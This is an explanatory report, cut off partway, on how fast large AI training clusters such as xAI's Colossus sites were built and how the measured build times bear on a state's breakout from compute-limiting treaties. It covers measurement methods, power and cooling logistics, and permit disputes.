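# How fast large AI training clusters have been built since 2023, and what this implies for a state breakout

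## What a training cluster is, and how its build time is measured

An AI training cluster is a large group of specialized computer chips that share a fast network so they can work together on one training run, the computation that produces an AI model. During the run, the chips pass large amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, a little at each step. More computation tends to yield more capable models, so developers have kept enlarging their clusters. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on about 25,000 chips, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI estimates that by December 2026 the site with the most computing capacity, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had the equivalent of about 1.1 million chips of a faster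 type.

Companies finished some of these clusters within months, but others took years. Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit how much computation anyone may use for training. A state that broke such a limit would need a cluster, and the companies' record is the main evidence on how quickly it could get one. That record is easy to misread because a "build time" can be measured between many different start and end points.

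### The parts of a cluster

Most of the chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, from the American company Nvidia, though Google and Amazon also use their own designs. A server holds several chips along with ordinary processors and memory, and a rack is a cabinet of servers a little over two meters tall. One common rack, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs. According to Epoch AI, it draws more than 100 kilowatts, which is enough for 100 American homes and about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data center uses. A cluster of 100,000 such GPUs needs about 1,400 racks, which would cover less than 700 square meters if placed without aisles. Much of the rest of the site is used to bring in electricity and carry away heat.

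Air cannot remove heat fast enough from racks this dense, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the hall. Outside, the water commonly loses its heat through evaporative cooling towers, where some of it evaporates, or through air-cooled chillers, which blow air over refrigerant coils. Electricity comes from the grid through a substation, from gas turbines on the site, or from both, and diesel generators usually stand by for outages. A greenfield build starts on land with no usable building, while a retrofit converts an existing building, such as a factory.

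Chips become a training cluster when a network connects them. In a large training run, each chip handles part of the model or of the data, and the chips must keep exchanging results to stay in step. A chip waiting for data does no useful work. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network Meta used for its Llama 4 models, with more than 100,000 GPUs working synchronously. One layer of switches connects the GPUs in a rack, a second connects the racks in a zone of the building, and a third connects the zones. Further links join the top layers of neighboring buildings. The delay between GPUs in different racks of the same zone is 7 times as long as within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings.

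Meta could therefore spread one cluster over several nearby buildings and add buildings one at a time, but only with a network designed for the purpose. It also needed new software, because Nvidia's standard communication library was limiting at this scale. Meta's engineers wrote their own library, which allowed a run on 96,000 GPUs to begin up to 11 times faster. A state with 100,000 chips in scattered server rooms would have neither the network nor the software in place.

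A large site may not be a single cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center, whether or not they are networked together, if they are close to each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart), run AI chips, and share a hardware owner or facility operator. In this report, "campus" means a site of this kind, and its capacity is an upper limit on the capacity of any cluster it contains.

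### Counting chips and megawatts

Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count says little. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which expresses computing capacity as a number of Nvidia H100 chips at peak performance. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the peak rate for calculations with 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in frontier training:

H100e = (number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

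When xAI added 30,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips to its first Memphis site in 2025, the estimated capacity rose by 76,000 H100e, so each B200 counted for about two and a half H100s. Clusters reported as having "100,000 chips" can therefore differ widely in capacity. H100e measures only peak speed, so two clusters with the same H100e can train at different rates if one has a poor network.

The other common measure is electrical power, which is given either as IT power or as total facility power. IT power is Epoch AI's term for the power available to servers, network and storage. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and other building loads, and is typically around 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The 96 sites in the database as of December 2026 together match this ratio, with 19.6 gigawatts in total and 15.1 gigawatts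 of IT power. The ratio varies by site. It was 1.4 in March 2026 at the campus in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle equips for OpenAI, with 288 megawatts in total and 206 megawatts of IT power.

The difference between total facility power and IT power matters most at one gigawatt, a figure the industry often quotes. A campus with one gigawatt of facility power has perhaps 770 megawatts for its computers. In December 2026 only one site in the database, Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, exceeded a gigawatt of IT power. Companies do not always say which figure they mean. When Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would rent more than 300 megawatts at xAI's first Memphis site, Epoch AI had to presume that this was IT power.

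### Breakout

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control, where it commonly means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb (Arms Control Association, *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2020). Estimates for Iran were two to three months before the interim nuclear deal of 2013. The 2015 agreement extended this to about twelve months, and its supporters said the extra months would give other countries time to respond.

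People mistook the figure for the time to a finished weapon. Leaked reports of an Israeli assessment from June 2020 put the fissile material six months away and the bomb about two years away, with both times counted from the same decision.

In AI, a breakout is a state's attempt to train a prohibited model after deciding to break or leave an agreement. The state may already own plenty of chips, bought legally for other uses, but lack a working cluster. Assembly time is the part of the breakout the state spends turning the chips it has into a working cluster.

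Assembly time matters because, at several months, it could easily be the longest stage of a breakout attempt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. It would also ban groups of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. If chips sustain 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while 100,000 would need three and a half hours. The limit would therefore barely delay a state that already had the larger cluster. Even a run the size of the one behind xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would take that cluster only about ten weeks.

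In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses build times to set how much notice a country should have to give before it withdraws from an agreement. The notice period should give signatories time to stay ahead of a state outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to train at the permitted limit and is starting to build the facilities. Finke recommends four months, because the fastest build of a frontier data center so far took about that long. Scher and colleagues propose twelve months in their draft. Finke concedes that build times could fall, particularly if the agreement restricts data centers small enough to be easier to build.

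*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is a game theory analysis centered on the response window, the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance. In an illustrative calculation, a follower needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader when the pause begins, but only 5.74 months two years later, because the stock of computing power has kept growing. Once the window drops below 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from the agreement.

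In Gan's equations, research can use installed computing power as soon as it exists. If a cheating state first had to assemble a cluster, those months would presumably lengthen the window, and an extra three or four months is a lot compared with a threshold of seven. There would be no such delay if the state expelled the inspectors from a cluster already in operation.

### Where the clock starts and stops

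A build time means little unless its start and end points are given, because companies, journalists and analysts choose different ones. They may count from the first search for a site, its purchase or lease, the first construction work, or the arrival of the first rack. Some count to first power, when the site begins to draw electricity for its computers, or to first training, when any part of the cluster does its first reported training work. Others count to full operation, when all the chips planned for a stage are in place and usable, or to the day the campus reaches one gigawatt.

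| Start | End | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| First site search | Full operation | How long does a company need if it has money and a plan but no site? |
| Purchase or lease | First training | How soon can an owner get some use out of a site it has chosen? |
| First construction | First power | How fast can builders and utilities make a site ready? |
| First construction | One gigawatt | How fast does a campus grow to the largest current scale? |
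| First rack | First training | How long do installation and networking take in a hall that already has power and cooling? |

xAI's first Memphis site shows how far the answers can lie apart. Nvidia (2024) announced that the builders had needed 122 days, without stating when the count began or ended, and that training started 19 days after the first rack reached the floor. The dated entries in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* begin with a new road on the site on April 24, 2024. From there it is 109 days to the first 25,000 H100e and 131 days to 100,000. All four numbers can be correct. Someone who worries about a state with an empty, fully equipped hall should look at the 19 days, while the scenario in Finke, where construction is only beginning, calls for one of the longer figures.

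The start of the first training run is an especially imprecise end point, since a developer can begin training on a fraction of the chips while electricians are still working in the next hall. The time to reach one gigawatt depends heavily on how large a campus the owner set out to build. It ranged from 1 to 3.6 years across the sites that Epoch AI compared in November 2025, based partly on forecasts.

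### How Epoch AI dates a build

Much of the public evidence on these dates comes from a database run by Epoch AI, which estimates that it covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%). Epoch's analysts find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then collect three kinds of evidence on each one.

Satellite images show when crews clear the land, when roofs go on and when cooling equipment appears. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites arrive roughly every three days, clouds permitting, but are too coarse to show detail. Commercial images can show the individual fans on a chiller, but they are sporadic. Permits are the second source. Backup generators and gas turbines pollute the air, so their owners must apply for air quality permits, and the applications often include blueprints and the number of buildings. The third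 source is what companies disclose in reports, on earnings calls or on social media.

To get from pictures to megawatts, the analysts count cooling units. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, predicts how much heat a unit can remove from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas follow:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

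Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of total facility power to IT power at full capacity. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. If the number and type of chips are public, Epoch AI calculates IT power from those instead, which it considers more reliable.

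For one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts at first mistook air-cooled equipment for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half the estimate. The estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of the available reference values, but Epoch AI tuned the model on those same values, so this range probably understates the error. The more useful figure is for IT power, where an estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the estimate is 200 megawatts, the true value would usually be between about 140 and 280. Outsiders cannot easily repeat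 the work starting from the satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that the published method does not explain in detail how to analyze them.

In its comparison of build times, Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction to "first operational", the first sign of a live electrical load or of a finished building with power and cooling. Outside observers usually cannot see when the computers start, so Epoch AI assumes by default that a building becomes operational 150 days after its roof is complete, which leaves time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI delays the operational date until the equipment appears.

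The default lag may well be reasonable as an average, but a date based on it assumes how long fitting-out takes, so it can't show how quickly a builder in a hurry could do it. The rule would also make no sense for a retrofit, where the roof may be decades old. Nvidia reported that the whole first Memphis build took 122 days, which is shorter than the default lag alone.

Construction milestones are often observed after they happen. A new image or filing can reveal that a campus has passed one gigawatt when it has already reached 1.2 or 1.5. If the first clear image comes twelve days after the bulldozers arrive, the build looks twelve days shorter than it was. Late evidence of completion has the opposite effect, so proof of power that appears thirty days after the switch-on makes the build look thirty days longer.

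Estimates can also be too early. The third and fourth buildings at Abilene looked complete in images from March 24, 2026, and Epoch AI had expected them to be running by April 1. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational there, which matched only the first two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for that day moves the date for the third and fourth buildings to late May, and the date for the last two from July to November. The May date is still a judgment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* explains that the analysts allowed one more month after Oracle's post, partly because this would match the time the first building had taken.

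Company statements are an imprecise guide to build times. Some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, others when the computers are online, and there can be weeks of work between the two.

### The critical path

Build time depends on how much the jobs overlap as well as how long each one takes, so even an exact figure doesn't explain why a build took that long. For example, a hypothetical site might need 60 days for the building, 90 for the power supply and 75 for the cooling, and then 20 days to install and connect the racks. Doing these jobs one after another would take 245 days. If the first three could all start on the same day and each took as long as before, the racks could go in once the slowest, the power supply, was ready, and the total would fall to 90 + 20 = 110 days.

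Project planners call the chain that sets this minimum the critical path. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, from the US government's audit office, defines it as the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities. Here it consists of the power supply and the racks. The other jobs have slack, or "float". The building could finish 30 days late and the cooling 15 days late without delaying completion, so paying a second crew to put up the walls in half the time would not shorten the total. Faster power would shorten it, but only until another job became the slowest. If the power supply took 60 days instead of 90, that job would be the cooling, and the total would drop by 15 days to 95.

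The overlap is also an assumption. If the cooling crew cannot start until the building is up, the longest chain of tasks runs through the building, the cooling and the racks, and the project takes 155 days no matter how quickly the power arrives.

Build time depends on what the builder already has. If all three jobs overlap, a ready-made building saves no time, because the power supply still takes 90 days. A site that already has enough power saves 15 days. If the building, power and cooling are all in place, only the 20 days for the racks remain. The 19 days that Nvidia reported from Memphis cover roughly this last step.

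## Colossus in Memphis: 100,000 chips in a disused factory

Crews had worked on xAI's Memphis site for about ten weeks before the first rack arrived in early July 2024. xAI, the AI company Elon Musk launched in 2023, also started with several things most builders lack: a sound factory building, a large gas main in the road outside, and some chips that Nvidia had already delivered to another of Musk's companies. The often-quoted figure of 122 days doesn't account for these advantages, and the 19-day figure also excludes the ten weeks of site work.

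### The factory and the search for a site

xAI writes in *Our gigafactory of compute* that others told it the build would take 24 months. To avoid waiting for a new building, it looked for a vacant factory and reportedly considered eight locations around the country (Scientific American, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*). It chose a former Electrolux appliance plant in an industrial park in southwest Memphis.

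Electrolux had stopped production at its Memphis plant in June 2022. On December 27, 2023, Phoenix Investors (2023), a landlord that specializes in old factories, announced that an affiliate had bought the plant. The building had 785,000 square feet of floor space (about 73,000 square meters), ceilings up to 40 feet high, air conditioning throughout, a cooling tower, heavy electrical feeds and 61 loading docks.

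December 2023 is better read as the month when the building came onto the rental market than as the start of xAI's project. Phoenix announced its purchase of the building, offered it for immediate lease and called it ready for its next manufacturer, which would be odd if a tenant were already at work inside. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, from the newsletter infrastructureresearch, calls the purchase unannounced and treats it as the project's hidden start. It says xAI had already been building for six months by June 2024.

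The first dated contact with xAI is from March 2024. Gwen Fisher of the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, told the Memphis television station WREG that on March 3 the company wanted to be running by June 1. The Chamber's president pitched the city to Musk on a video call on March 10, according to Surrett in *Behind the Musk deal*. xAI's *Why we chose Memphis* also dates the company's arrival to that month. The dates when xAI signed the lease and began its search in other cities do not seem to be public.

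The site's utility connections are better documented. The *2025 xAI Update* (2025) from the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), lists a 16-inch gas main and a 20-inch water main that already ran along the road, and an adjacent substation that supplied 8 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimate for the finished cluster works out at about 1.4 kilowatts of IT power per chip. At that rate, 8 megawatts would run fewer than 6,000 chips, even with no power set aside for cooling. The gas main was far more useful to xAI than the substation, because it could fuel turbines that generated electricity on site.

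xAI also avoided some delays by asking for little. It sought no tax incentives, so no government body or elected official had to review the project, as ProPublica reported. Utility officials who knew of the plans signed nondisclosure agreements, and council members told reporters that they had learned of the project only on the day of the announcement or the night before, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024).

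The Stack's *Has Elon Musk's xAI broken a supercomputer deployment record?* put the price of an H100 chip at $30,000 to $40,000, so 100,000 of them would have cost $3 to $4 billion. xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, but other companies were competing for the same chips, so having the money did not guarantee prompt delivery. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* that xAI gained a head start by taking chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. It is unclear how many it took or when xAI placed its own orders.

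### From the first road to 100,000 chips

Epoch AI's record of construction at the site begins with a new road on April 24, 2024. The project became public six weeks later, on June 5, when Greater Memphis Chamber's *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024) described it as still awaiting approval from several authorities, including the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies MLGW.

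Musk posted on July 22 that training had started at about 4:20 that morning (Tom's Hardware, 2024). The post is xAI's most direct statement on when training began. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, took the exact time as one of Musk's running jokes about the number 420 and doubted that real training had begun, since engineers would first need time to debug and tune the system. The July date is therefore best read as the first reported training, which may have been little more than a trial run.

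The last column of the table gives the number of days from each event to September 2, 2024, when Epoch AI counts the first 100,000 chips as operational.

| Date | Event | Source | Days to 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 27, 2023 | Landlord announces purchase of the factory | Phoenix Investors | 250 |
| March 3, 2024 | xAI wants to be running in Memphis by June 1 | WREG | 183 |
| March 10 | Musk hears the city's pitch | Surrett | 176 |
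| April 24 | First construction, a road on the site | Epoch AI | 131 |
| About May 2 | Start implied by "122 days" | Musk, quoted by Hetzner | about 122 |
| June 5 | Public announcement | Greater Memphis Chamber | 89 |
| About July 3 | First hardware arrives, 19 days before training | Musk, quoted by The Stack | about 61 |
| July 22 | First reported training | Musk, quoted by Tom's Hardware | 42 |
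| August 11 | 25,000 H100e, 35 megawatts of IT power | Epoch AI | 22 |
| September 2 | 100,000 H100e, 139 megawatts of IT power | Epoch AI | 0 |

The start and end dates of the build rest on different kinds of evidence. A road is easy to see from above, and if it was there on April 24, work had begun by then. Outsiders can't see 100,000 chips switch on, and Epoch AI probably took the September 2 date from Musk's announcement that day. *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024), based on a tour of the site later that year, describes four halls of 25,000 GPUs each as up and running. Supermicro, which supplied many of the servers, paid for the article, and xAI approved it. The tour supports the number of chips but doesn't settle whether all of them were working on September 2.

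### What the 122 days count

The figure comes from Musk's post of September 2. He wrote that xAI had brought the cluster online over the Labor Day weekend and that "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days." Nvidia gave the same number for the supporting facility and the computer together, and xAI repeats it on its website. Musk, Nvidia and xAI do not say on which days the count starts and ends.

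The 122 days begin on May 2 if counted back from Sunday, September 1. As a rough check, xAI also counts 276 days from "groundbreak" in May 2024 to February 2025, when it had doubled the cluster. May 1 to February 1 is exactly 276 days, so both counts may well start from the same groundbreaking in early May. The groundbreaking could also have been later in May if the doubling finished later in February.

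Epoch AI's dates give 131 days, about nine more than xAI's 122. xAI may regard the road as preparation and count from the start of work on the building. The difference is too small to matter for most purposes, and 122 days is a reasonably good figure for the time from the start of construction to the announcement of a 100,000-chip cluster.

Changing the start date makes a much larger difference. Counted from March 3, the build took 183 days, 50% longer than Musk's figure, and that still leaves out the search in other cities, the financing and the chip orders. The 183-day count is probably the best available figure for a company that has money and a supply of chips but no site. Counting from the public announcement makes the build look too short. Hetzner wrote that xAI had chosen Memphis only in June, and the headline gave a build time of three months. June 5 to September 2 is 89 days, but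 the site already had a new road in April.

### Nineteen days to first training

Musk gave the 19-day figure before Nvidia did. In an interview in July, he said it took nineteen days "from getting hardware to beginning training". If training began on July 22, the hardware arrived around July 3.

In the same interview, Musk said that xAI had managed to "install and bring online a massive new training centre" in 19 days. Other evidence rules out the literal reading that all 100,000 chips were installed in that time. Data Center Dynamics cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that about 32,000 GPUs were on site around July 22, with the rest due online by the fourth quarter. Epoch AI estimates that 25,000 H100e were operating on August 11, almost three weeks after the reported start. The two estimates are compatible if some of the chips on site had no power or were still being tested.

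At 64 GPUs per rack, 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,560 racks. To finish in 19 days, crews would have had to install and connect 82 racks a day. Over the 61 days from July 3 to September 2, the rate is a more believable 26 a day. Epoch AI's dates imply a faster pace at the end, with 75,000 chips added between August 11 and September 2, or about 53 racks a day. That rate measures how quickly the chips were switched on, however, and many of the racks may have been in place for weeks without power.

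The Stack questioned Musk's claim to a record because the chip company Cerebras had set up its Andromeda supercomputer in three days in 2022, but Andromeda consists of only 16 machines. Installation times can't be compared without knowing how many chips were installed, and Nvidia's 19-day figure doesn't include that number.

xAI spent about 70 days on preparation, from the first road to the first rack in July. First training followed 19 days later, also in July, and xAI declared the full stage of 100,000 chips online 42 days after that. The 19 days understate the time needed to install a large cluster, because most of the chips probably started running during the 42 days that followed.

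### Work in parallel

During those 131 days, xAI worked on many parts of the project at once and used temporary substitutes for several of them so that later work did not have to wait. It also refitted an existing factory instead of putting up a new shell, which the builders in Abilene had to do because they started on open land.

The building still needed a lot of work inside. Kennedy, who also visited during construction, saw massive pipes for cooling water and crews moving huge power cables into place. He thought only a surge of experts from many companies had made the pace possible. xAI also offered high pay, advertising in the summer of 2024 for a superintendent in Memphis at $165 to $240 an hour, according to WREG.

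Electricity was the hardest part. xAI wanted 150 megawatts, but the old substation could supply only 8. MLGW planned to raise its capacity to 50 megawatts by August 1, 2024, at a cost of $760,000. MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts* lists the conditions for further power: TVA's board had to approve the full 150 megawatts, xAI had to agree to cut its consumption when the grid was short, and crews had to improve a transmission line and build a new substation. Data centers of this size typically wait years for such a connection.

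xAI brought in mobile gas turbines instead. They began to appear in June 2024, and by September at least 18 stood beside the factory, according to Michigan Public. The turbines took the place of the grid connection for the time being, so the company could install and run chips while the utility was still studying the request. For fuel, xAI only had to pay for an 8-inch tap to increase its gas service.

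It is less clear that the turbines could power the whole cluster by September 2. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, estimated that they could supply 50,000 homes. The same article equates 150 megawatts with 100,000 homes, which would put the turbines at about 75 megawatts. This conversion is rough, and the real capacity may have been much higher. The grid could have added at most 50 megawatts, if MLGW finished its upgrade on time. The total of 125 megawatts is less than the 139 megawatts that Epoch AI estimates for the computers without cooling. So xAI may have had all 100,000 chips connected that weekend without being able to run them all at full load.

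**Batteries.** Gas turbines and the grid both cope badly with sudden changes in load, which training causes because the chips all pause together to exchange results. Musk told an interviewer in August 2024 that the cluster's demand could swing by 10 to 20 megawatts. xAI's engineers put Tesla Megapacks, battery units the size of a shipping container, between the power supply and the computers to absorb spikes lasting only milliseconds. Kennedy writes that this made the installation more reliable. The batteries therefore let xAI train on a weak temporary supply, though it is uncertain how many were working by early September, since Kennedy's pictures include Megapacks still waiting to be installed. By May 2025 the site had 150 megawatts of Megapacks, which also served as backup in outages.

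Accounts of the build often say that xAI built its new 150-megawatt substation in 97 days. Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a vendor's blog post that cites the Chamber, gives the normal time as two and a half years. The newsletter infrastructureresearch dates completion to August 2024, which would place the substation within the 122 days.

That date is hard to reconcile with nearly all the other evidence. TVA's board approved the power in November 2024 (Louisville Public Media, 2024). On January 7, 2025, the first 150 megawatts were still not online, and xAI was relying on temporary generators while the utility scheduled construction of the substation (Mathews, 2025). Epoch AI's entry for March 6, 2025 describes a second substation as almost connected, presumably counting the old one as the first. The Daily Memphian's *From partial records to massive bills* found that xAI's electricity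 bills rose in April, when it seems to have connected fully to the new substation for the first time. Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) announced on May 1 that the site was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid.

The 97 days could still be the correct construction time. If crews finished in March or early April 2025, they would have started around December, soon after TVA's vote. But the figure would then leave out the months of studies and approvals, and it is irrelevant to how xAI got its first 100,000 chips running.

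If xAI had waited for the substation instead of using turbines, it could hardly have run the full stage before spring 2025, about a year after construction began. According to the Chamber, Phase I, presumably the same 100,000 chips, reached "full operational capability" on May 1, 2025. By that definition the build took 372 days. The additional 241 days had little to do with computing, since the chips had been in use on turbine power through the winter. xAI needed that time to replace an improvised power supply with a permanent one.

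Liquid cools only some of the parts in each rack. Fans draw air over the rest and push it through a heat exchanger in the rear door, which works like a car radiator. Because each rack removes its own heat, xAI did not have to fit the hall with large air handlers, which must have shortened the refit.

xAI's 2024 cooling plan included an evaporative cooling tower, but the site relied at least partly on air-cooled chillers, which arrive as finished units. Epoch AI saw the last of these disconnected or removed only in February 2026, after xAI had added large cooling towers. According to Introl, xAI rented about a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States to get started. That fraction is secondhand and best treated as an anecdote, but rented chillers would explain how the halls had cooling before the permanent equipment existed.

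**Racks and network.** Dell and Supermicro both supplied servers, so they could prepare racks in parallel and xAI did not depend on either one alone. The layout also let xAI start gradually, because each group of eight racks, with 512 GPUs in total, forms a small cluster of its own. xAI could bring up one group, or one hall, while electricians worked on the next. Epoch AI's figure for August 11, 25,000 H100e, happens to equal the capacity of one of the four halls.

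Connecting the groups took a lot of manual work. Each server has eight GPUs and nine fast network links, one for each GPU and one for the ordinary processors. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs therefore needs 12,500 servers and about 112,500 links, not counting those between switches. Technicians cut every optical fiber to length, fitted its ends and labeled it. Kennedy met some of them at work in August, weeks after the reported start of training, so the cabling overlapped with the first use of the cluster.

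For the network, xAI chose Nvidia's version of Ethernet, the technology used in ordinary office networks, over InfiniBand, a more specialized system common in supercomputers. Nvidia, which sells the equipment, reports that its version sustained 95% of the possible data throughput during training, while standard Ethernet would manage only 60% at this scale because streams of data collide. These figures don't show that an Ethernet cluster is faster to install. But xAI probably saved time by buying the switches and network cards as a finished product, while Meta had to write its own communication library for a cluster of similar size.

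Because so many jobs overlapped, the critical path is hard to establish from outside. Before July it must have run through the last job the first hall needed, but no public schedule identifies that job. From July on, power is the most likely constraint, because xAI had racks in the hall, more turbines kept arriving, and the number of chips Epoch AI counts as operational rose fourfold in three weeks.

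### The dispute over the turbines

xAI had no air permit for its turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides, gases that worsen asthma and help form smog. The Southern Environmental Law Center estimated that the 18 turbines could emit 130 tons a year, in a part of Memphis where residents already suffer from elevated asthma rates.

The Shelby County Health Department told reporters that xAI didn't need a county permit yet. It said it regulated gas-burning generators only if they stayed in the same place for more than 364 days, and that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was responsible for mobile turbines. The EPA said it had issued no permits either and was looking into the matter. xAI did not respond to Michigan Public. The company finished installing its first 100,000 chips while it was still unclear which agency was responsible.

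xAI applied in early 2025 for a permit to run 15 permanent turbines. Four months later, the law center flew over the site twice and found 35 turbines in operation, by which time xAI had also doubled the number of chips. xAI's first public appearance before residents came that April at a health department hearing, where one of its executives, Brent Mayo, read a statement, according to ProPublica. On May 1, the Chamber announced that the turbines for the first phase would leave within two months, now that the grid had taken over. About half of the operating turbines were to stay until a second new substation was ready.

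The county granted the permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, after the law center threatened to sue. xAI responds to the criticism by citing this permit, and says that under it the site would be the lowest-emitting facility of its type in the United States. This response covers the 15 permitted turbines but not the emissions of the larger, unpermitted fleet in the year before.

The permit took around half a year from application to approval. If the county had required one before the first turbine could start, approval might have taken longer than the 122-day build. Scientific American reports that in January 2026 the EPA declared that temporary turbines above federal emissions thresholds may need permits after all. By then xAI was using the same method at its second Memphis site, with the turbines just across the state line in Mississippi.

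## Expanding Colossus and building Colossus II

xAI reports that it completed each stage of its Memphis build-out faster than the last. It gives 122 days for its first 100,000 chips, 92 days to double that cluster, 91 days for the first cluster at a second Memphis site, Colossus II (also written Colossus 2), and 64 days for the second cluster there. By Epoch AI's dates, the same four stages took 131, 168, 233 and 169 days, so the later three all took longer than the first.

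The stages also involve different work. On a new site, the builder has to bring in power, cooling and a network before any chip can run. Expanding a running site requires more of all three, but the builder already has crews, suppliers and much of the design. If the builder only adds chips to a finished hall, most of the work is delivering and connecting racks.

| Stage | Kind of job | IT power added | Company's count | Days between Epoch AI's dates |
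|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first 100,000 chips | New site | 139 MW | 122 days | 131 |
| Colossus, next 100,000 chips | Second stage on a running site | 139 MW | 92 days | 168 |
| Colossus, 30,000 GB200 chips | Added chips | 62 MW | None given | 155 |
| Colossus II, first cluster | New site | 239 MW | 91 days | 233 |
| Colossus II, second cluster | Second stage on a running site | 251 MW | 64 days | 169 |
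| Colossus II, next phase | Second stage on a running site | 456 MW | None given | 70 |

The last column gives the time since the date of the previous stage or, for a new site, since the first visible work on the ground.

### Doubling the first cluster

Musk announced the doubling of Colossus on September 2, 2024, in the same post that announced its first 100,000 chips. He expected it to reach 200,000 "in a few months", including 50,000 of Nvidia's newer H200 chips. Fortune (2024) noted that he still had to obtain the H200s. Epoch AI dates the completed expansion to February 17, 2025, when xAI had all 200,000 chips online and reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of them.

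xAI's 92 days must have started after September 2. If they had started that day, they would have ended on December 3, but on December 23, when xAI (2024) announced a new funding round, it wrote that it would double the cluster "soon". The company's timeline also suggests a later start. It gives 276 days between groundbreaking and 200,000 chips, which is 62 days more than the 122-day and 92-day stages combined.

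Counting back 92 days from February 17 gives November 17, 2024. xAI may have counted from when the new chips began to arrive or from when crews started on the next halls, but outsiders can't tell because it has never published the start date. The 92 days may well be accurate for the installation work. But 168 days is the better figure for how soon a builder can double a cluster it has just finished, because xAI had already announced the expansion when the 168 days began.

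The 30,000 GB200 chips that xAI had added by July 22, 2025 are the closest example of adding chips to a finished hall, but the build time is unknown because the start date isn't public. In September, crews removed some air-cooled chillers while adding large cooling towers, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's usable capacity from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e. It restored the higher figure only in November. The chips were presumably in their racks the whole time, but for about two months the site seems to have lacked the cooling to run a quarter of its capacity.

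### A second site in a ready-made warehouse

For Colossus II, xAI again started with an existing building. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) dates the start of the project to March 7, 2025, when the company bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis and two adjacent sites. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records land clearing next to the building a week earlier, on February 28, so work may have begun before the sale closed.

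By August 22, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues could count 119 air-cooled chillers, enough for roughly 200 megawatts, and they wrote that xAI had gone from nothing to 200 megawatts in six months. But they measured to the arrival of cooling equipment, and the power supply was not yet ready. In Epoch AI's image from September 8, several gas turbines were in place but not fully connected. They looked connected on October 19, and Epoch AI counts the first cluster as online from that day, 233 days after the land clearing. The cluster may have come online between the two images, but even September 8 was 192 days after the clearing.

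SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, reported much shorter build times to investors that June, ahead of its stock market listing. It said it had brought about 110,000 GB200 chips online at Colossus II, with about 210 megawatts of "compute power", in 91 days, and a second cluster of 110,000 GB300 chips and 220 megawatts in 64 days. SpaceX presented the 91 days as an improvement on the 122 days at the first site, and compared both with a benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt greenfield build. It did not disclose the starting point it used for any of these figures.

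The size of the clusters is not seriously disputed. Epoch AI uses SpaceX's chip count and finds it consistent with the cooling equipment in the images. Its figure for the first cluster is 239 megawatts rather than 210 because it interprets "compute power" as the power of the GPU servers, excluding other computing equipment.

The 91 days can't have run from the purchase of the warehouse to a working cluster. Counted from the purchase, they ended on June 6, 2025, but the turbines still lacked connections in the image taken three months later, and the site had no grid power.

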